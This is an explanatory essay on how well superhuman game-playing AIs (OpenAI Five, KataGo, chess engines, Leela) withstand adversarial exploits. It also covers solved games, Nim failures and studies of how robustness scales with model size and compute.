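OpenAI Five, which played the full team game of Dota 2, lost two matches against professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019, after much more training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match was limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. Two games are a small sample, but OpenAI Five was plausibly superhuman with these heroes.

Later that month, OpenAI let anyone play against the program online for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. The program lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams, so its win rate was

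(7,257 − 42) / 7,257 ≈ 99.4%

This is a precise estimate of average-case performance. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate would be about 0.4% to 0.8%. The figure is an average over the teams that chose to take part and the strategies they used.

The win rate is much less informative about the worst case. Suppose one strategy beat OpenAI Five 90% of the time and every other strategy always lost. If teams had used the winning strategy in 47 of the 7,257 games, they would have won about 42, and the program's overall win rate would still have been 99.4%. Scored the same way as KataGo's, its exploitability would be at least 0.8 out of 1. A program with no such weakness that occasionally lost to excellent teams could have the same win rate.

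The event could also have missed a winning strategy altogether. If each team had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying it, the chance that none of the 3,193 teams did so would be

(1 − 0.001)<sup>3,193</sup> ≈ 4%

Four days of public play were likely to reveal a strategy that one team in 1,000 would think of. If only one team in 10,000 would think of it, the chance of missing it rises to 73%.

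The distribution of the losses is more informative than the win rate. The 42 human wins were shared among 29 teams, and one team reportedly won ten in a row. If every team had had the same 0.58% chance of winning each game, the chance of a team winning ten given games in a row would have been less than 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. That team must have been much stronger than most, or have found a method that worked repeatedly.

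Players who discussed the event described a common plan of avoiding large battles, using heroes that can become invisible, and attacking several parts of the map at once so that the program had to keep responding. This resembles MaNa's harassment of AlphaStar and suggests that some winners repeated a method. But splitting an opponent's forces is a standard strategy in Dota 2, and a team that can win ten games with it may be very good in ordinary play too. To separate the effect of the method from the players' skill, OpenAI would have needed to know how the same team did against the program without the plan, or how weaker teams did with it.

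### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

The best Go players have rarely faced top programs on equal terms since AlphaGo. Lee Sedol lost four of the five games in his 2016 match against it. He won the fourth (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016) after AlphaGo misjudged the position following an unexpected move, but he could not cause a similar failure in the last game. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three games against a stronger version in 2017.

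Go professionals now normally need a handicap against programs. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes Lee as saying in March 2026 that he had lost to a program even with a two-stone handicap. He barely won a later game in which he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds a move.

The conditions were similar when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in July 2026, receiving two stones in each. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

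| Game | Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

(The Chinese report gives 299 moves for the second game. The figure of 290 comes from 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.)

Shin's two-stone handicap gave him roughly one extra move at the start, which is very valuable on an empty board. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls it "only a slight advantage", but 羊城晚报 puts Shin's starting lead at about 17 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning for the third game. Both leads are more than twice the roughly 7 points White normally receives for moving second.

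Shin planned to protect this lead. In the second game he opened with Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long, complicated sequence that many programs used to misplay. 羊城晚报 explains that he chose it because it settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that he thought at one point that he would lose. In the third game he avoided major battles and secured territory, as he had said he would. At move 80 he began an attack that strengthened his position along the top and in the centre, then played carefully until the end.

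Shin's wins do not resemble the cyclic attack. Playing safely with a large lead is ordinary good strategy against people too. The reports mention no misjudged ring or other gross error by KataGo, and one of his two wins was close. His play may still have suited KataGo's limitations. The program's search assumes that its opponent will reply roughly as it would itself, so it is unlikely to choose a slightly worse move that would confuse a human. This makes it less effective at overcoming a handicap against a weaker player, which is different from being exploitable.

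### How superhuman KataGo was in that match

KataGo's 20 seconds a move still allowed a substantial search. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, 10 million visits took more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, 20 seconds would allow at most

10,000,000 × 20 / 3,600 ≈ 55,000 visits

Newer networks and different hardware would change this number, but even a tenth of it is far above the roughly 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate that their KataGo network surpassed every human. The time limit probably weakened KataGo somewhat but left it above human level.

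The scores support this. Shin started the third game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him. In the second game, which Shin also won, KataGo gained 12.5 points if his starting lead was 17. These figures overstate the difference in skill if Shin gave up a few points to avoid risk, as a player with a safe lead often should.

Shin won two of only three games, so the 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning such a game is wide, from about 9% to 99%. The match is consistent with KataGo having an advantage of around two stones over the world's best player under these time limits, but the advantage could be somewhat smaller or much larger. The Phoenix report notes that KataGo had dominated earlier games in which it gave professionals two stones, and that most experts would have considered a single win by Shin a success. His result was a surprise,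 but it does not suggest that he could have won without the handicap.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. That may be true of official matches against professionals, but players had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack several years earlier. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to beat a KataGo-based bot after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Shin, a far better player, needed to receive a two-stone handicap. The programs, settings and dates differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is much too large for ordinary playing strength to explain. It shows how much more an exploit can achieve than good play.

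Shin's match did not test whether the cyclic attack still works. According to Go Magic, the match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help, so Shin had a reason to play normal Go. The match also ended eight days before the release of KataGo's first official version with support for transformer networks.

### Ke Jie on playing "dumb"

In August 2026, Ke said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing "dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explained that researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same. In his account, the human plays messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly loses. He said this can work even after giving the program nine handicap stones, and that it depends on a bug rather than superior strength.

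Much of this matches Pelrine's wins and the experiments by Wang and colleagues. But Ke's description of the method is misleading, because the cyclic attack follows a definite plan even though it looks clumsy. Random moves do badly against KataGo once it searches even a little.

Ke's claim about the best current programs goes further than the published evidence, which stops at KataGo's network of May 2024 and does not establish that the much stronger networks of 2026 have the same weakness. The report describes no game in which Ke himself used the method against one of them.

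Ke also said that he would certainly have won in 2017 if he had known about the bug. Nobody outside DeepMind can test this conjecture, because the company retired AlphaGo after that match and never released the program. There is some evidence for it, since AlphaGo was similar in design to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and people have beaten both with cyclic attacks.

But even if AlphaGo shared the weakness, Ke would not have been guaranteed a win. The adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo without retraining, so an attacker may need to adapt the method to each program. Pelrine had many practice games to learn how his opponents would react, while Ke had three games against a program he could not run at home. He might well have beaten AlphaGo with the right preparation, but "certainly" is too strong.

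### Why public play can miss an exploit

Most people who play a strong program want to improve, win a prize or see how well they can do. These goals encourage sensible play rather than a search for the program's worst mistakes. Professionals are the most skilled players, but they are also the most used to doing what usually works. A person with an odd idea may get only one chance to try it, and may never face the same version again.

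| Test | Games | Conditions for finding an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's final ladder rating | 90 | Opponents did not know which account was the program |
| OpenAI Five's online event | 7,257 | Teams could replay the same program for four days |
| Shin's match with KataGo | 3 | Shin could practise against public versions of KataGo |
| Training of KataGo's cyclic adversary | About 1 million | The adversary could query frozen copies and learned from every game |

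KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. Nobody is known to have found a reliable way to exploit large rings in that time, although Wu already knew that Go programs misjudged them.

Human opponents found the Dota 2 bot's weaknesses within days, both because they had a strong incentive to experiment and because the exploits were easier to discover. A player who led away a few creeps could see the tower losing health, and one who bought faster boots or similar items could tell within minutes whether they helped. Players could stumble on part of a method, notice that it worked, and improve it.

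The cyclic attack gives a player almost no such encouragement. Surrounding the ring is slow, and most of the board appears lost in the meantime. Someone who checked the position with KataGo would usually see a near-certain win for the program until almost the end. Because people trust KataGo's evaluations more than their own, they would have had good reason to abandon the attack just before it worked. An adversary in training learns from the final result instead of deferring to those evaluations.

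## Chess engines and solved games

Chess players used to draw with, and sometimes beat, stronger chess programs (engines) by steering towards positions that the engines misjudged. These methods have almost stopped working, so chess is the best historical evidence for the view that such weaknesses are temporary. The evidence is indirect, because the engines that people exploited evaluated positions using hand-written rules, not anything they had learned.

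### Anti-computer chess

A traditional engine looks a limited number of moves ahead and then uses an *evaluation function* to estimate which side is better. Most engines use *alpha-beta search*, which skips a line of play once it is clear that one player has a better option elsewhere. Older evaluation functions mostly added up the values of the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a bishop or knight as about 3 and a rook as 5, and adjusted the total for features such as king safety.

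The *horizon effect*, which Hans Berliner named in 1973, comes from the limit on search depth. If an engine looks 12 half-moves ahead and an attack takes 20 to succeed, the engine treats the attack as harmless until it is well under way. The limit can also make an engine give up material needlessly. Suppose it is bound to lose a bishop within 12 half-moves, but giving up a pawn delays the loss to the 14th. The bishop then looks safe, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well.

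Human players took advantage by keeping the position *closed*, with the pawns locked together and few open lines. Little happens within the engine's horizon in such a position, and a person can prepare an attack slowly. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games against Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing patiently for long-term advantages, although the eight-game match ended 4–4. Players also built *fortresses*, defensive set-ups that a side with fewer pieces can hold indefinitely. An evaluation function that mostly counts pieces wrongly favours the side with more of them in a fortress.

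Hikaru Nakamura combined these ideas in 2008 to beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a game with three minutes per player. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how it went:

1. Nakamura opened passively and let Rybka advance its pawns until they were completely blocked.
2. He gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was now ahead on material, but rooks are almost useless without open lines.
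3. Neither side could make progress. Chess has a rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw, which was a serious mistake.
4. Rybka was very short of time and missed a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271.

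Rybka was probably superhuman in ordinary play. According to ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match*, the grandmaster Vadim Milov played two normal games against it with the white pieces, losing one and drawing the other. In a later handicap game, Rybka started a pawn down and the position closed early. Milov built up an attack while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late to respond.

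Nakamura's win took the skill of one of the world's best players at this speed, and Rybka's shortage of time helped him. Drawing was much easier. The chess writer Mackenzie describes reports of Nakamura, rated 3300 on a chess server, deliberately giving up pieces to block the position against an engine rated 3600. A player rated 300 points below an opponent is expected to score about 15%, and a draw counts as 50%, so every draw raised his rating.

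Mackenzie reached a similar position by accident in 2004, after blundering away material to a weakened version of the engine Fritz. Fritz let the position become blocked when a human opponent would have opened a path for the rooks. It then moved its pieces back and forth and agreed to a draw on move 192. A later version at full strength still put White 2.6 pawns ahead after 15 minutes of analysis, though a person could tell within seconds that White had no way through. Like KataGo's adversary, the blockade works against a strong engine but would lose to a much weaker human.

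### Why the methods stopped working

In 2014, Nakamura played four games against Stockfish, an open-source engine and by then the strongest in the world. He had help from an old version of Rybka in two games and an extra pawn in the other two, but lost 3–1. In the second game he again blocked the position. Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that he seemed to be waiting for Stockfish to weaken its own position to avoid a draw. Stockfish did not fall for this trick, which had beaten Rybka. Nakamura opened the position himself on move 115, following Rybka's analysis, and lost 32 moves later. He might have drawn if he had kept it closed.

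In that match, Stockfish had no access to *endgame tablebases*, which are databases that give the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. It also used a hand-written evaluation function rather than a neural network. It was still far harder to beat than Rybka had been, so neither tablebases nor neural networks were needed for that improvement. Tablebases could not have helped much against blockades anyway, because blockades usually leave too many pieces and pawns on the board.

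Deeper search probably explains why slow attacks fail. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish now searches more than 500 million positions a second, so an attacker has to hide a threat much further ahead. Deeper search helps less against a fortress. An engine that looks 40 half-moves ahead finds only shuffling and still misjudges the position by counting the pieces. It would have to search about 100 half-moves to reach the draw under the 50-move rule.

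Engines needed better evaluation to handle fortresses. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, records how its evaluations differ from its later search results and uses these differences to correct its evaluations of similar positions. Its developers say that this and other changes made it significantly better at evaluating fortresses and detecting stalemates. They were still working on fortresses 18 years after Nakamura's win, which suggests that the weakness faded gradually.

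Stockfish adopted neural evaluation in 2020 with version 12, which won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost in matches against version 11. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) explain in *Chess AI* that the network has only four layers and learned to predict the score the old hand-written evaluation function would give after a moderately deep search. The network takes about twice as long as the old function to evaluate a position, but each evaluation includes some of the benefit of looking ahead. In 2024, the developers removed the hand-written function altogether.

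Humans had already stopped being competitive with chess engines before Stockfish adopted neural evaluation. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, the last without a neural network, could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion spent three minutes on a move, Stockfish would need 0.18 seconds. The estimate covers only strength in ordinary play, but it suggests that neural evaluation does little to explain why humans stopped winning.

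The last cause is mass testing. Volunteers lend computers to Fishtest, which plays each proposed version of Stockfish against the current one, and the developers keep changes that improve results. At its busiest in 2019, Fishtest played 25,600 games a minute. It is very good at detecting small gains in average strength but, like self-play, it can miss a weakness that both versions share.

Better average results can also justify a change that weakens play in some positions. In 2024, Stockfish's developers added a second, smaller network. Removing it in Stockfish 19 improved play in positions where it had underperformed. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18, which means scoring about 56% against it. Stockfish 18 was already stronger than any human, even on old or cheap computers.

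### Positions that engines still misjudge

Composed chess problems can reveal weaknesses that ordinary games do not. Gijs van Breukelen composed a famous one in 1970, and the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is far behind on material but can force a win, partly by giving up a knight and promoting pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.

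Maharaj and colleagues gave this problem to Stockfish 14 and to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. After 77 seconds on an ordinary processor, Stockfish favoured Black and did not rank the winning move among its top five. On a corrected version of the problem, it found the forced checkmate after about 24 minutes and 1.9 billion positions. Stockfish saves time by searching unpromising moves less deeply, and a sacrifice by the side that is already losing looks unpromising. Stockfish 17 reaches the same quality of analysis at least six times faster than version 14, so it might need about four minutes if the speedup applies here.

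Leela did not find the win after searching 60 million positions. The researchers estimated that this was 34 times as much computation as Stockfish had used, after allowing for the different hardware. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on a wrong first move. When they played the correct first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's network is better at choosing what to search, but its mistakes also do more harm to the search.

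A composer created this position, and nothing suggests an opponent could force it in a real game. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a more worrying example from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. Leela overlooked a forced checkmate in five moves and still could not find it after examining more than a million positions, although an alpha-beta search would find it almost at once.

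*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measured how common such errors are without needing to know the right answers, by comparing evaluations of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board should not change the evaluation if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, and neither should playing a forced move. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 rotated or mirrored positions. In another test, Leela evaluated 400,000 positions, mostly from strong players' games, before and after its own recommended move, and the evaluations differed by that much in 0.03% of them. In one of these, the recommended move was a blunder that cut its side's estimated chance of winning from 68% to zero.

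Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If the trend continued, a thousandfold reduction would take about 2,000 to 480,000 times as much search. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per evaluation, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions, but in 0.2% to 0.5% of cases when a program repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency. Stockfish also produced multiple inconsistent evaluations.

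These results show that superhuman chess engines make many rare errors and that an attacker can find them faster than by chance, but not that the errors lose games. The rotated positions had only a handful of pieces and no pawns, and they were set up directly. In a game, an opponent would have to reach one against an engine trying to win.

### Whether an opponent could force such mistakes

No published work appears to have trained an adversary against full-strength Stockfish or Leela, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. In the closest experiment, Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess agent. The attack stopped working as the agent improved, and they blamed the failure on their method.

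The absence of known exploits in chess is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack would be. KataGo also had no known reliable exploit for about three years after its release. Chess engines have faced more scrutiny, since players spent decades looking for their weaknesses and engines of very different designs play each other constantly. But none of these opponents could play a million games against a frozen engine and learn from every result.

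Such an experiment is feasible. Both engines are open source, and an adversary could start against old versions of Stockfish and move on to stronger ones, much as KataGo's adversary did. It could also begin by trying to draw, which would give it something to learn from before it could win.

One good reason to expect chess to be harder to exploit than Go is that draws are common. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, which would make the value of the game 0. An opponent who draws every game against Stockfish would then gain nothing beyond that value, so even a completely reliable blockade would not make Stockfish exploitable in the strict sense. To win, an opponent has to induce a mistake large enough to turn a draw into a loss. In Go, where the extra half point rules out draws, the smallest mistake can decide a balanced game. But the possibility of draws would not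 have protected KataGo against the cyclic attack, because it usually lost more than 100 points to it.

The way chess engines search probably matters more. Suppose a search has examined 100 positions after a move. It rates 99 of them 0.9, but in the other, the opponent has a reply that wins by force, with a value of −1. An AlphaZero-style search averages the results and gets

(99 × 0.9 − 1) / 100 = 0.881

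so the move still looks excellent. The average falls only as the search returns to the winning reply again and again. Alpha-beta search assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply, so it gives the move a value of −1 as soon as it finds that reply. One correct calculation overrides any number of mistaken evaluations.

This method suits chess because a typical position has only about 35 legal moves, compared with about 250 in Go. In the best case, alpha-beta search to a depth of *d* half-moves examines roughly *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions, where *b* is the number of legal moves. For 16 half-moves, this is about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> positions in chess and 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> in Go. At 500 million positions a second, the search would take 75 minutes in chess and almost 1,000 years in Go. Real engines prune far more than this, which is safer in chess than in Go because many disasters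 in chess involve an immediate capture or a threat to the king.

Stockfish's robustness may come more from its hand-written search than from learning. Leela is more like KataGo than Stockfish is, and it missed a checkmate, which shows that an AlphaZero-style engine can overlook things that a conventional search finds easily. Researchers would find out more about learned systems by attacking Leela than by attacking Stockfish.

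### What it means to solve a game

Tests against an adversary can only reveal weaknesses. Solving a game can prove that a program has none. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What is known |
|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the starting position, but not how to achieve it |
| Weak | A practical strategy for each side that achieves this result from the starting position |
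| Strong | The result of perfect play from every position that can arise |

The game of Chomp shows that it is possible to know which player can win without knowing a winning strategy. Two players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned square in one corner loses. Each bite removes a chosen square and everything beyond it, away from the poisoned corner. Suppose the first player takes only the square farthest from the poison. Either this move wins, or the second player has a winning reply. In that case, the first player could have opened with the same reply, since it removes the farthest square too. So the first player can always win, but the proof doesn't identify the winning moves.

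A weak solution is enough for robustness. A program that follows one has zero exploitability, although it may not have a strategy for positions that its own play avoids.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Connect Four, which the first player wins with perfect play, is small enough to be strongly solved. An updated version of *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) cites a strong solution that M. Böck computed on consumer hardware in 2025. Limit hold'em, a poker game with hidden cards, has been solved only approximately.

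Takizawa weakly solved Othello, which has about 10<sup>28</sup> possible positions, and showed that it is also a draw. The method relied on a strong existing engine, Edax, to guess the answers and then to prove them:

1. Edax estimated the value of positions with 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game.
2. A search picked out a much smaller set of these positions. If the estimates for this set were right, the game had to be a draw.
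3. For each position in the set, the program repeated the procedure to choose positions with 36 empty squares.
4. A modified Edax solved those positions exactly on a supercomputer. Where an answer contradicted the estimate, the program selected more positions and continued until the proof was complete.

The resulting player looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, and Edax then calculates the remaining moves perfectly. Takizawa did not have to solve most Othello positions, because a player that has one good move can ignore what would follow the others.

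Solved games also allow an exact test of learned players. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared an AlphaZero-style agent with perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. The agent played both games strongly but not perfectly. They also tested a version that learned from exact solutions as well as its own games, a method that can be used only for solved games.

### Learned players and the rule for Nim

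Zhou and Riis chose Nim, a game whose perfect strategy can be stated in a few lines. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The best move can be found by writing each heap as a sum of distinct powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and counting how often each power appears across the heaps. If every count is even, the player to move is losing, because any move makes at least one count odd and the opponent can always make them all even again, until no counters are left.

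One position they tested has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The counts of 8s, 2s and 1s are odd. The player has to change all three by reducing a single heap, and only the heap of 9 contains an 8. Taking away its 8 and its 1 and adding a 2 leaves a heap of 2. The only winning move is therefore to remove seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 0, 2, 2 and 4 as the counts of 8s, 4s, 2s and 1s.

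The trained agent's policy output gave 97.4% probability to removing eight counters instead. Its value output correctly rated this move as losing, but the search did not find the winning move. The reported percentages imply that the search tried it once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. The game has just 3,840 positions, so a simple program would have found the winning move by checking them all.

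This mistake does not by itself make the agent more exploitable. An opponent can reach the position in one move from the starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 by taking two counters from the heap of 7, but an opponent who moves first can already force a win by taking the entire heap of 9. When the agent moves first, it correctly takes the heap of 9, so the position never arises.

Zhou and Riis draw a similar distinction between a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position. A champion has zero exploitability. But they measured champion-level play by Elo ratings against earlier versions of the same agent, which are weak evidence of how the agent performs in the worst case.

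The stronger evidence is that the value output became less accurate as the game grew. With five heaps, it eventually identified the winner in about 90% of positions. With six, it was right in just over 60%, and with seven, it did little better than chance. The agents' ratings still rose during training, although the seven-heap agent eventually stopped improving. Positions are hard to evaluate because every counter matters equally. If one heap is hidden, the others give no indication of who is winning, whereas most of a chess or Go board usually gives a good one.

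Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap agent's network with a table that stored each position separately, the agent chose the best move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which made removing one counter at a time the best strategy. The original network learned this version within ten rounds of training.

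None of these agents was superhuman, since anyone who knows the rule can play Nim perfectly. They also used a small network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, so a better design might do well. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes one possible improvement, which is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. The network can then learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move, and its accuracy rises, while a network given only the current position stays near chance. The failure here depended on what information the network received, and more training of the same kind would probably not have fixed it.

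### How far Go is from a solution

Go has no such short rule, and exact checking is possible only on tiny boards. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says researchers have fully solved the 5-by-5 board and perhaps 5 by 6, but not 6 by 6. He thinks a proof for 7 by 7 is probably beyond current computers. Each point can be empty, black or white, so a 7-by-7 board has about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> arrangements, far fewer than Othello's 10<sup>28</sup> positions. But an Othello game ends after at most 60 placements, while captures in Go reopen parts of the board and can make games much longer.

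Wu used months of computing time to analyse 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 Go boards with KataGo. The analysis confirmed many of the lines people had worked out by hand on the 7-by-7 board, and found a surprising move that gains Black a point under Japanese rules. The analysis is very strong, but it does not prove these results.

The 9-by-9 board, a popular size, is much further from being solved. KataGo's normal network kept changing its evaluations there, so Wu trained a special one for several months and used it to build an opening book. Many side variations still had evaluations such as a 70% chance of winning, whereas in a solved game every position would be a certain win, loss or draw.

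The post *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that a recent expansion made the book about 70% larger. Most of the main lines rated as drawn kept that rating, but some positions deeper in the book went from being rated as wins to being rated as losses. On the full 19-by-19 board, which has more than four times as many points, people can check KataGo's evaluations against the truth only in positions simple enough to analyze completely.

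## Whether robustness grows with model size and compute

Nobody can prove that a full-size Go program has no weaknesses, but researchers can measure whether weaknesses become harder to exploit as systems grow. They disagree about what to expect.

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a common assumption among AI safety researchers that systems will become robust as they become more capable. In the case it sets out for this view, current systems may offer only "a facsimile of intelligence", and once systems are truly intelligent, "many of these problems will naturally go away". Supporters can add that Go networks are tiny compared with large language models. They can also cite a theoretical argument that a network needs many more parameters (its adjustable numbers) to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. In a smooth fit, small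 changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. If small networks fail because they have too few parameters for a smooth fit, their failures are weak evidence about large networks.

FAR.AI found this view plausible but thought that robustness would probably need its own research. Its essay warns that robustness may "continue to lag behind average-case capabilities", with Wang and colleagues' attack on KataGo as the main evidence. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood an attacker with ample resources. The poker program Cepheus is arguably an exception, though it has no neural network. FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about methods for building safe AI that would still work if some of the systems involved were exploitable.

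A third position is that scale helps mainly when combined with training against attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues write in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) that "increasing model size alone does not reliably improve robustness", but that "adversarial training becomes more and more effective on larger models". Several of them work at FAR.AI, and their position refines the essay's more than it contradicts it.

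### Size and playing strength in board games

Experiments on game programs have mostly measured what size does for ordinary strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board on every turn. The study defines playing strength, γ, so that an agent's Elo rating is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(γ). In Connect Four, when the agents had enough training, strength grew with the number of parameters *N* as

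γ ∝ *N*<sup>0.88</sup>

In Pentago, playing strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.87. An agent with ten times as many parameters as its opponent is about 7.4 times as strong and should score 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%. Strength also grew as training compute to the power 0.55 when the network had the best size for the budget, so an agent with ten times the compute has an expected score of 78%. Both trends continued until the agents were close to perfect play.

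Larger networks do not always play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, strength rose with size up to a point and then fell. They propose the following explanation:

1. Pieces leave the board during both games, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings become some of the most common positions in training.
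2. A larger network has the capacity to learn many more endings, and their correct values stay fixed throughout training. The values of opening positions keep shifting as the agents improve.
3. The network becomes more accurate on endings and less accurate on openings. The largest Oware network at first improved on openings, then got worse late in training.
4. Search can solve most endings without the network's help, so the agent gains little from the endings and loses a lot in the openings.

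The explanation is incomplete, because removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem in Oware. It also probably doesn't apply to Go, where games usually end with a full board and rarely reach the same final position.

The study's findings on rare positions are more relevant to robustness. Connect Four agents' evaluations became steadily less accurate as positions became rarer, even though the most common positions were mostly openings, which are the hardest to calculate. Larger agents were more accurate overall.

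The frequencies of positions roughly followed *Zipf's law*, under which the *n*th most common position appears about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. If a network learned positions strictly in order of frequency, and its size limited how many it could learn, handling positions ten times rarer would take a network about ten times larger. This estimate is rough, because accuracy declined gradually as positions became rarer. But it suggests that increasing size alone would be a slow way to remove a weakness as rare as KataGo's misjudgement of large rings.

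Neither study trained an adversary against its agents, so the results concern average-case performance. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how exploitability changes with scale in AlphaZero-style programs.

### Image classifiers and the predicted ceiling

Researchers have measured robustness in image classifiers for much longer. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people usually cannot notice. The best classifiers label almost every unaltered picture correctly. The best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% over about six years, almost entirely through adversarial training.

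Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computing power could take this. They trained 320 classifiers, varying the size of the network, the strength of the attacks in training and the use of artificially generated pictures. The best accuracy under attack at each level of compute followed the formula

accuracy = 50.86 × compute<sup>0.01</sup>

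Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times as much compute. This estimate is very rough because a small change in the exponent would change it enormously. The classifiers also covered only a hundredfold range of compute, and the team had no repeated runs to estimate the error from.

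The formula describes one family of training methods, and other researchers had already reached 71% when it appeared. Debenedetti and colleagues could not fully reproduce some earlier results. One published recipe gave them 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%, which suggests that small details of training can matter more than a tenfold increase in compute.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) improved robustness without using more compute by choosing better combinations of network size and data. One of their classifiers beat the previous record-holder by about one percentage point with the same training budget and less than a third as many parameters. With more compute, they set a new record of 73.71% robust accuracy.

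They also fitted formulas that allow for a ceiling, which predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect artificial data. To see why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best classifier got wrong. Assuming people would correctly label the other 7,371, average human accuracy was 90.46%, almost the same as the predicted ceiling.

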